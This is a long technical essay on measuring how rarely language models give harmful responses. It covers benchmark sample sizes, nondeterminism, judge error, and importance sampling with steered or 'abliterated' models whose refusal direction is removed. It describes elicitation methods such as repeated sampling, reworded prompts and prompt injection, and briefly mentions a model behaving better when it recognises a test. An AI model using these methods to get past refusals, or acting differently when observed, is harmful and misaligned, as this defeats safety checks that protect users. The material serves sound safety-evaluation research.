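Testers often run benchmarks at temperature 0 to get repeatable results. At that setting, repeating a request 10,000 times adds almost no evidence, because the responses are nearly identical and not independent trials. The rule of three then applies with n close to 1. In the figures from Angell and colleagues, the first column shows what such a test finds, and the second shows what users can get at temperature 1.

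Users and outside testers often can't set the temperature to 0. A developer who tried to set a GPT-5 model's temperature to 0.2 got an error message stating that the model accepts only the default value of 1, according to *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. GPT-5.2, however, accepts a temperature when the developer turns its reasoning off, according to a table in another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. Where the setting is fixed, testers at least sample at the same temperature as customers.

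Even at temperature 0, a shared server can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B produced 80 different responses when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

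Larsen attributed this kind of variation to rounding in graphics processors, but rounding is only part of the cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. The same calculation run twice on the same processor still gives the same result. However, a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the random draws.

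Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether batching can turn a refusal into an answer. In three small models at temperature 0, changing the batch conditions altered 0.51 percent of the safety labels. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which lowers the rate to about 0.16 percent. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scorer had misread. In a larger study of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39 percent, and changes from answering to refusing were about twice as common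 as the reverse.

To confirm the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 of the cases that had changed. On the standard server software, 22 changed again, but none did with calculations that don't depend on batch size. At 0.16 percent, batching is a small source of variation next to random sampling. But that is 1 in 625, so a tester who wants to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 at temperature 0 can't ignore it. The effect may also extend to higher temperatures, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes it as a shift in the model's token probabilities.

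A company could still reduce the risk by serving its product at temperature 0, because asking again would then usually get the same refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes a way to get this benefit without making every answer repetitive. The system generates the most likely response and checks whether it opens like a refusal. If it does, the user gets that refusal; otherwise, the system discards the text and samples a new response at a high temperature. This should stop a user from getting past a refusal by repeating a request, but a reworded request is a new prompt, and its most likely response may not be a refusal.

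### Larger models

The experiments with thousands of repeats used small open models, and there is less data on large commercial ones. GPT-4o, one of the four models in Broadwater's study, also had a failure rate above zero with 100 responses per prompt. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with altered wordings of requests that they normally refuse. Both refused more than 94 percent of the altered prompts, but about a third of the original requests had at least one altered version that got through. More than 20 percent of the altered prompts for texts such as ransom notes got through, while none of those for working malware did.

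Both models are now several generations old, and neither study measured harm as rare as 1 in 10,000. The percentages from the small models can't replace the missing data, because the way a company trains its model makes a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B are about the same size, but after 10,000 samples one had failed on 74 percent of requests and the other on 18 percent.

The arithmetic carries over to any system that samples its responses. Ten clean repeats are consistent with an elicitation probability of up to 26 percent, whether the model has 7 billion parameters or a trillion. The effect of wording probably carries over too, because the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o results show the same pattern.

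Commercial services also have defences that the small models lacked. A separate filter can block a harmful response before it reaches the user, and the company can notice an account that sends the same refused request thousands of times. Nobody can impose either defence on someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

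## Auditing eight safety benchmarks: how much a clean result is worth

Most published safety tests send a few hundred different requests once or a few times each. AdvBench, one of the best-known collections of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and HarmBench has 400. If a model answers none of AdvBench's prompts harmfully, the 95 percent upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. Someone deciding whether to release the model may also want to know how much this result should change their mind. Kaur calculates this for eight test sets and finds that a clean result is strong evidence against common harms but almost no evidence against rare ones.

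### How far a clean result moves belief

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under "elevated risk" its harm rate is p_u, and under "acceptable risk" it is a lower rate, p_s. In most of the examples p_s is half of p_u. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean test under elevated risk divided by the chance under acceptable risk:

[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

By Bayes' theorem, the tester multiplies their earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the risk is acceptable.

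If a test uses 520 prompts and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 under elevated risk and 1 in 2,000 under acceptable risk, the chance of a clean result is 59 percent under elevated risk and 77 percent under acceptable risk, a ratio of 0.77. After a clean result, a tester who started at even odds would lower their estimate of the chance of elevated risk only from 50 to 43.5 percent. With miss rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.073, and the estimate drops from 50 to 6.8 percent.

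The same method gives a ratio of (p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n−1) for a test with exactly one harmful response. The table converts both ratios into probabilities for a tester who started at even odds and ran 520 prompts.

| Elevated harm rate (acceptable rate is half) | Chance of elevated risk after a clean test | Chance of elevated risk after one harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.8% | 12.8% |
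| 1 in 200 | 21.3% | 35.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43.5% | 60.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% | 66.6% |

The clean test moves belief further from 50 percent than the single failure does in the top two rows, but not in the others. Both move it equally far when the harm rate is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), where r is p_s divided by p_u. If r is one half, that rate is (ln 2)/n, or 1 in 750 for a test of 520 prompts and 1 in 144,000 for a test of 100,000.

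Kaur uses this crossing point to argue against critics who call benchmarks worthless, since a clean result on a common harm outweighs a failure. That comparison is a little odd. At 1 in 100, the tester expects 5.2 harmful responses from the elevated-risk model and 2.6 from the acceptable one, so a single harmful response, like a clean result, is evidence for the acceptable model. A single harmful response counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below about 1 in 375.

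For rare harms, one failure can at most double the odds in favor of the higher of the two hypothetical rates, because they differ only by a factor of two. A failure is much stronger evidence against the claim that a model can't produce some output at all. If a reproduced failure has a 1 percent chance of being a false alarm, Kaur's ratio for it is 100. A clean test barely affects that claim, because a model that rarely fails would usually pass too.

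### What the eight test sets can support

Kaur calls the chance that a model with harm rate p passes a test clean, (1 − p)^n, the probability of false certification.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
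| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The eight test sets range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5 percent at a harm rate of 1 in 100. None has the 2,995 needed at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

To make a claim about belief instead, the tester has to choose how far the odds should move. The counts below are again calculated with acceptable risk set at half of elevated risk.

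| Clean result cuts the odds of elevated risk by | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How large a factor to demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. Release is the better choice only if the odds of elevated risk fall below 1 in 100, so the regulator needs the factor in the bottom row. Even for harms at a rate of 1 in 100, AdvBench's 520 prompts support a factor of 10 but not the one the regulator needs.

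Comparing two models is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 1 in 200 and a rate of 1 in 100. The chance would be 23 percent with AdvBench and 19 percent with HarmBench.

Kaur calculated the audit's results from the number of prompts and harm rates assumed from published estimates, without running any models on the test sets. Two of the eight benchmarks don't measure harmful answers. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur includes them because companies cite all eight to support the same kind of claim about release.

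### Prompts that come in families

All these counts treat every prompt as an independent trial. But benchmark builders often reword a limited number of templates to make their prompts, and a model that refuses one version of a template tends to refuse the others.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 153, or 29 percent of n. With 10 prompts per family and the same correlation, the effective sample size is 53 percent of n.

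Kaur warns that the formula describes the variance of an average and only approximates how clustering affects a clean result. A beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate, handles zero failures directly. For 520 clean prompts in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, it gives an upper bound of about 1.2 percent, compared with 0.57 percent if the prompts are independent and 1.9 percent if the tester uses 153 in the rule of three. The 29 percent figure is therefore somewhat pessimistic here, but clustering still roughly doubles the bound.

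A tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because the estimate depends on how failures cluster and a clean test has none. The tester has to take the value from an earlier test that had failures or make a cautious guess.

### What counts as one trial

Repeating each prompt makes the count ambiguous. When Anthropic released Claude 2 in 2023, it reported that the model had given a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. The tester had sampled five responses to each prompt at temperature 1, for a total of 1,640.

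Four of the 328 prompts counted as failures, a rate of 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't give the number of bad ones. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses was bad, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad, a rate of 0.24 to 1.2 percent. According to the report, about half the responses to one of the four prompts were bad, so failures clustered by prompt.

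Even if all 1,640 responses had been clean, the upper bound on the harm rate would depend on whether the unit is the response or the prompt. It would be 0.18 percent for the average over the 328 prompts tested, but 0.91 percent for other prompts of the same kind, because the test sampled only 328 of them.

More recent reports give more detail, but not consistently. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning on and no extra detectors, 2.68 percent of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. Because the card reports both figures, readers can see that the system stopped about 97 percent of attempts but still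 failed in about two thirds of the scenarios when the attacker kept trying.

Another test, on influence operations, used 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. A clean score would put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 2 percent if all 160 conversations are independent and 17 percent if only the scenarios are.

For requests that would endanger children, the same card gives Opus 5 a harmless rate of 100 percent, with no margin of error or number of prompts. Fable 5.1 scored 99.90 percent, plus or minus 0.15, a range that extends past 100 percent. Symmetric margins like this work badly near 0 and 100 percent, and the textbook formula gives a margin of zero when there are no failures. The rule of three would give a sensible upper limit on the failure rate, but readers would need the number of prompts to apply it.

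A clean result can be reported properly in one line. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, reports that the system refused 0 of 288 legitimate research plans. It gives the 95 percent upper bound on the refusal rate, 1.03 percent, and states that this bound assumes the plans are independent. The result concerns wrongful refusals, but the same format would work for missed harm. Kaur looked at nine public reports from AI developers and found only one result with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the nine gave the information needed to correct for clustering.

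### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

A hundred probes by one expert count as one trial because they build on one another. An expert who starts with an unpromising idea may spend all hundred refining it, so the hundred failures come mostly from one choice. To get a second trial, someone else has to start without knowing what the first person tried.

This makes the count much smaller, but a campaign can provide far more evidence than a prompt. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90 percent of elevated-risk models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

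A failed campaign by a team that breaks nearly every model provides much less evidence. If the team breaks 90 percent of elevated-risk models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.67, and even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failure by the more discriminating team. Red-teaming reports usually give the attack success rate, but a high rate doesn't distinguish the two teams.

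These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and measuring real ones is difficult. Measuring the 90 percent requires a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, on which the team can show that its methods work. Kaur notes that companies often build such models but hardly ever publish how often their testers succeed against them. Measuring how often a team would break a model whose risk is acceptable is even harder. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would also make a failed campaign look more reassuring than it should.

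The system card for Fable 5.1 reports that an outside company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts against it and could not obtain output usable as a cyberweapon. If the prompts were independent trials, 6,700 clean results would limit the rate of such output to about 1 in 2,200. But the manual prompts probably built on one another, and the card doesn't break down the total by campaign.

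### Test prompts and real prompts

A clean result puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for the mix of prompts the test samples from. Suppose one type of request always gets a harmful answer, and it makes up 1 in 10,000 of the prompts the tester samples from but half of what users send. A test of 3,000 prompts will be clean 74 percent of the time, even though half of users' requests will get a harmful answer. The tester can't rule this out by running more of the same test unless they know something about how the two sets of prompts are related.

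Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that people had typed into public chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the benchmark prompts averaged about 0.18 in similarity to one another and 0.06 to the real questions. The benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use, as expected for lists of harmful requests, but they might still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against, and thinks building one should come before enlarging the benchmarks.

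Even a test that covers the right topics can cover them in the wrong proportions. Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts fell into ten topics of 52 each. A clean result would limit the harm rate to 0.57 percent for the whole set but 5.6 percent for any single topic, so a service whose users mostly ask about one topic couldn't rely on the lower figure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends weighting benchmark results by how often each kind of request occurs in real use, and points out that two systems with the same benchmark score can pose quite different risks once released.

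Finite tests can support some guarantees across several kinds of use. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026), study when a limited number of tests can support a claim about every environment in a known family. The more the environments differ, the more tests are needed. The tester has to describe the family beforehand, which is difficult when attackers invent new kinds of prompt.

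### Judges that miss harm

Suppose the judge recognises only a share s of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one. The test then records harm at a rate of s × p, so the condition for the upper bound becomes

(1 − s × p)^n = 0.05

and the bound is about 3/(n × s). With 3,000 clean trials and a judge that catches 60 percent of the harm, it is 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 1,000. The evidence in Kaur's framework weakens too. With 520 prompts and a judge that catches half, a harm rate of 1 in 100 looks like 1 in 200, and the chance of elevated risk falls only to 21 percent instead of 7.

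The tester can estimate s by having people label harmful responses and checking how many the judge catches. If it catches 30 out of 30, the 95 percent lower limit on s is 0.05^(1/30), or about 90 percent. Using that limit raises the bound by about a tenth, and the new bound holds with at least 90 percent confidence because it combines two 95 percent limits.

When the judge has flagged some responses, a fuller correction also allows for false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the method for tests in which a language model is the judge. If c is the share of harmless responses that the judge correctly passes, the share it flags is on average

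f = p × s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Solving for p gives (f + c − 1)/(s + c − 1), a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. For example, if a judge catches 90 percent of harmful responses, passes 70 percent of harmless ones and flags 36 percent of a test, the corrected harm rate is 10 percent. If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so the tester should use 3/(n × s) instead.

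*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains two weaknesses of the correction. First, the variance of the corrected estimate is the variance of the flagged share multiplied by 1/(s + c − 1)². For the judge in the example, this is about seven times the variance a perfect judge would give, even if the tester knows s and c exactly, and it is far larger for a judge close to guessing. Second, the correction carries over to a new set of responses only if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is harmful. A judge that does worse on one model's writing style, or on one topic, breaks this condition.

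*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five methods of attack. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, although earlier studies on more ordinary responses had found that judges agree closely with people. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognise explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A clean result in finance may therefore need a much larger upper bound on the filter's miss rate than a clean result in violence, even with equal numbers of prompts.

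These studies don't supply a value of s for a clean test. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only the responses that a judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, because reading the far more numerous unflagged ones would have used up the budget. The study therefore shows a lot about false alarms but can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. A tester with a clean result needs that number, and getting it means paying people to read responses the judge passed.

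### Two assumptions behind the limits

Kaur argues that below a certain harm rate, no benchmark of practical size can provide useful evidence of safety. That rate is about 1 in 72,000 if the benchmark has at most 100,000 prompts, p_s is half of p_u, and a clean result must halve the odds of elevated risk.

The 100,000 figure is an assumption about budgets. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, draws up to 10,000 responses to a single request, and the experiment by Angell and colleagues drew about 3 million from each model. At the price Broadwater estimated for testing small models, 100,000 responses would cost less than 10 dollars. If 3 million independent trials were that cheap, the limiting rate would fall in proportion, to about 1 in 2 million.

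But the 3 million responses came from only 313 requests. They are good evidence about those requests but, as the experiments with rewording showed, little evidence about others. Writing 100,000 prompts that differ enough to count as independent is much harder than sampling 100,000 responses, and so is checking the judge. Kaur's limit is therefore reasonable for now as a limit on varied prompts, but it doesn't apply to repeated sampling of a fixed list.

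The other assumption is that acceptable risk means half of elevated risk. Kaur chose it because companies often claim improvements of that size. In Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement, for example, the company described the model as twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses. The required sample depends heavily on this choice. Suppose the elevated rate is 1 in 100 and the tester wants a clean result to cut the odds tenfold:

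| Acceptable rate, as a share of the elevated rate | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2,281 |
| 50% | 458 |
| 10% | 255 |
| 0% | 230 |

In the last row the acceptable model never fails, so the likelihood ratio is the chance that an elevated-risk model passes clean. Counts therefore change by at most a factor of two if acceptable risk is lower than Kaur assumes. They grow without limit as the two rates get closer. A tester who only wants to show that the rate is below some ceiling can avoid choosing two rates by using the rule of three, which needs only one.

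### When a dangerous capability is absent

Companies also test whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as plan a biological attack, and often report that it can't. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats such a report as a statistical claim that the model succeeds at a rate below a threshold p_0. Calling the capability absent at a threshold of 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence takes 299 attempts without a success, by the same calculation that underlies the rule of three.

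A tester who insists on zero successes will often reject a model whose true rate is below the threshold. With a true rate of 1 in 200, a model would show no successes in 299 attempts only 22 percent of the time. A test that allows a few successes avoids this but needs more attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore propose a sequential test, which the tester can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average.

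*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formula for the sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After n attempts with no success, the running score is n × ln[(1 − p_1)/(1 − p_0)], where p_1 is a rate that the tester considers safe. This score is the logarithm of Kaur's likelihood ratio with the sign reversed. If the tester allows a 5 percent chance of error in each direction, the test stops once the ratio falls to 1/19. For p_0 at 1 in 100 and p_1 at 1 in 200, this takes 585 attempts without a success, and each success lengthens the test. Because the stopping rule is set in advance, the tester can check the score after every attempt without invalidating the error rate, which isn't true of the ordinary 95 percent bound.

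Testing many capabilities raises the chance of a mistake. If a model were right at the threshold on 20 capabilities, separate tests at 95 percent confidence would wrongly rule out at least one of them 64 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With 20 capabilities and a threshold of 1 in 100, each needs 597 clean attempts instead of 299.

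Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several well-known ones were too small to support the thresholds implied by the evaluations' policy claims. Kaur's calculations for rare harms lead to a similar conclusion.

However large the test, a clean result shows only that failures are rare under the testers' methods. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but can't establish an upper limit, since someone may later find a better way to draw the ability out. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses the companies of not trying hard enough to get the best performance from their models, and of not publishing enough for outsiders to judge how much this matters. If that is right, 299 failed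 attempts limit the success rate only for people who try no harder than the testers did.

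## Estimating rare harm with fewer samples

An upper bound is enough when the only question is whether a harm is rarer than some limit. Comparing two versions of a model, or predicting how many harmful responses a service will produce in a month, requires an estimate of the rate itself, which takes far more data.

Suppose a tester sends one prompt n times and the harm rate is p. The expected number of harmful responses is n × p, and for small p the count typically varies by about the square root of that number. The relative error is therefore about 1/√(n × p). Reducing it to 10 percent takes about 100 harmful responses, or 100/p samples. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is a million samples, 33 times as many as the clean trials needed to rule the rate out. Even then, about a third of estimates will be off by more than 10 percent. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal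 and colleagues (2026) put the requirement at 100 billion responses for a rate of 1 in a billion.

Two methods reduce this cost by sampling from a version of the model that refuses less often and working back to the original.

### Importance sampling

Statisticians use importance sampling when an event is too rare to count. They sample from a different distribution, in which the event is common, then correct for the difference. Angell and colleagues apply the method to requests that they had also sampled 10,000 times each. They draw the samples from a less safe model, which they call the proposal, and call the model under test the target.

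They make the proposal without training. They record the target's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtract the average for one set from the average for the other. The difference is a direction linked to refusing. Removing part of that direction from the activations while the model writes makes it refuse less often.

The tester draws k responses from the proposal, and the judge marks each one as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0). For each harmful response x, the tester works out p(x), the probability that the target would have written exactly that text, and q(x), the same probability for the proposal. The target doesn't have to generate the text. The tester feeds it in and multiplies the probabilities that the target gives to each token in turn. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the response's weight, and the estimate of the harm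 rate is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

For example, suppose the target gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the proposal does so half the time. If every harmful response has the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Among 500 responses from the proposal, about 250 are harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, which matches the target's rate of harmful answers.

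The estimate is correct on average because q cancels out. A harmful text x is sampled with probability q(x) and weighted by p(x)/q(x), so on average it contributes p(x). This holds only if the proposal q can generate every harmful text that the target p can. If q(x) = 0 for one of those texts, it is never sampled, and the estimate leaves out its share of the harm rate.

### Choosing the proposal

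How far a single estimate strays from the average depends on the proposal. Yang and colleagues split the relative variance of the estimate into two parts:

(1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's responses that are harmful. D measures how much the proposal's mix of harmful responses differs from the target's, and is zero if the mixes are the same. If r is one half and D is zero, 100 samples give a relative error of 10 percent, whatever the target's harm rate. Plain counting would need a million samples for the same error if the harm rate were 1 in 10,000.

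In practice D is hard to keep small, because the weight of a response is the product of the weights of all its tokens. If the proposal makes each token of a 100-token response 5 percent less likely than the target does, the response has a weight of about 170.

Angell and colleagues use two adjustments to keep the proposal close to the target. At each token they draw from a mixture of the two models:

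(1 − α) × q(token) + α × p(token)

With any α above zero, the proposal can produce every token that the target can. The proposal can also generate only the start of the response and then switch to the target for the rest. After the switch both probabilities are the same, so the later tokens don't affect the weight.

The ideal proposal would write nothing but harmful responses, each in proportion to its probability under the target. A single sample from it would give the exact harm rate, but nobody can build it without already knowing that rate. Angell and colleagues look for the nearest approximation with the cross-entropy method. They generate responses to a tenth of the requests, using random settings for the strength of steering, the mixing share α and the switching point. They then choose the settings that minimise

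−(1/k) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ) × log q(xᵢ)

where w(xᵢ) is the weight of each response. This favours the proposal most likely to write the harmful responses already found, and the responses most typical of the target count most. Trying out a setting takes no new samples, and the chosen proposal then serves for every request.

### Accuracy of the estimates

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched plain counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. They also tested it on flattery and made-up facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. It did at least as well as plain counting at every sample size, and the advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

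These are order-of-magnitude estimates. If 500 weighted responses give about as much information as 5,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones, a tester would expect at most one harmful response in an ordinary sample of that size. The typical error is then as large as the rate being estimated. Reducing it to 10 percent of the rate would still take 50,000 to 100,000 weighted responses.

The reference figures were imprecise too, since they came from counting harmful responses among 10,000. If 10 are harmful, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. Angell and colleagues also excluded from the comparison any request with no harmful responses in 10,000. The comparison therefore covers rates down to about 1 in 10,000, but the method also produces much lower estimates. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, it estimated Phi-4's harm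 rate at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to verify by counting.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable independent test of the method, on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate. For disinformation and harassment requests, which got harmful answers about 3 percent of the time, the estimates were 31 and 44 percent too low on average. For requests about illegal goods, which got harmful answers 1 time in 400, the average estimate was more than twice the true rate. However, Liu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and in two of the three categories their less safe proposal produced harm less often than the target did, which suggests poor tuning.

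A second experiment used a small story-writing model that produces a toxic story about once in 81,000 tries. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the importance sampling estimates varied by about three times the true rate, slightly more than plain counts from the same number of samples would. But a plain count would have been zero in 84 percent of runs, compared with 11 percent for importance sampling.

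Their own method, the weighted ensemble, samples only from the target model. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups, using the model's activations and later the harm score. It copies texts from sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that the total probability in each group stays the same. In the story experiment, the best version was about as accurate as plain sampling with twice as many samples. On the Llama requests, its errors were between 14 and 26 percent.

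### A precise estimate that is eleven times too low

Suppose the target's responses to a prompt contain type A harm once in 100,000 times and type B harm once in 10,000, so its total harm rate is 11 in 100,000. The proposal produces type A half the time but type B only once in a million. This can easily happen if the tester steered the model with examples that resembled type A.

In a sample of 1,000 responses from the proposal, about 500 contain type A, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimate is 1 in 100,000, which is one-eleventh of the true rate, yet its calculated error is about 3 percent. A second run would almost certainly give a similar estimate.

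The proposal can produce type B, so the method still meets its formal conditions, and the average over very many runs is correct. But type B appears in only 1 run in 1,000. When it does, its weight of 0.0001/0.000001, or 100, pushes the estimate up to 10 percent, about 900 times too high. The estimates from the other 999 runs are all too low.

Testers often check a proposal by calculating the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. Here it would be 500 out of 500, because all the type A responses have the same weight. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester can't tell from the observed weights whether the proposal covers harmful responses that have not come up. The cross-entropy method can't fix this, because it tunes the proposal on the harmful responses it has found.

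Liu and colleagues measured a failure of this kind. They set up the method of Angell and colleagues to estimate how often the story model's output reached a toxicity score of 5, and the estimate was within about 3 percent of the reference. They then lowered the threshold to 3, as a company might when it widens its definition of harm, and reused the same samples. The new estimate was 58 percent too low, at 1 in 8,300 instead of 1 in 3,500, because the proposal favored the most toxic stories. Estimates from reused samples were within about 2 percent of the reference for the best versions of the weighted ensemble.

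A modest number of responses drawn directly from the target can catch a large error in the estimate. In the example with types A and B, 30,000 such responses would contain at least two harmful ones 84 percent of the time. If the estimate of 1 in 100,000 were right, that would happen less than 4 percent of the time. A check of this size can't catch an error when the harm the estimate missed is much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

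### Extending a line from an unsafe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, published in 2026, uses a series of models between the safe and the unsafe one. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. At every token, the method blends the logits of the original model with those of an "abliterated" copy, from which the developers have removed the refusal direction:

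blended logit = α × original + (1 − α) × abliterated

At α = 0 the text comes from the abliterated model, and at α = 1 from the original. The technique adapts a method from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's method pushes the logits beyond those of the trained model, away from those of an earlier version, to bring out rare behaviour that training introduced.

The method first looks for a blend that complies with a harmful request at least half the time, drawing ten responses at each step. It then raises α in steps of 0.05, back towards the original model, and draws up to 100 responses at each step until none comply. When the compliance rate is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises. The method fits a line to those points and extends it to α = 1 to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

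To see why the line is nearly straight, suppose the model chooses between refusing and complying at a single token. Blending the logits makes the log-odds of complying exactly linear in α. For small probabilities, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so the logarithm of the probability is nearly linear too. The line bends as the probability approaches 100 percent.

Suppose the compliance rate is 10 percent at α = 0.4 and 1 percent at α = 0.6. The rate drops tenfold for each step of 0.2, so extending the trend gives 1 in 10,000 at α = 1. But if the 1 percent comes from one compliant answer among 100 responses, chance could easily have produced two, and the estimate would then be 1 in 1,250, eight times higher. Fitting more points reduces this problem, but any error in the slope has a larger effect the further the trend is extended beyond the data.

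The developers tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, using HarmBench requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They had 100,000 responses to each request and divided the requests by whether any of those responses complied. They then compared how well different methods could separate the two groups using a much smaller sample of responses. Logit Path Extrapolation matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it also beat importance sampling.

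The 30-fold saving is not comparable with the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues report. The Qwen test measured how well a method ranked requests, and a method can rank them well while getting all the rates wrong by the same factor. The importance sampling in that test also drew from the abliterated model without the mixing, switching and tuning that reduce the error. The two groups are also not cleanly divided, because a request with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37 percent chance of showing no compliance in 100,000 responses.

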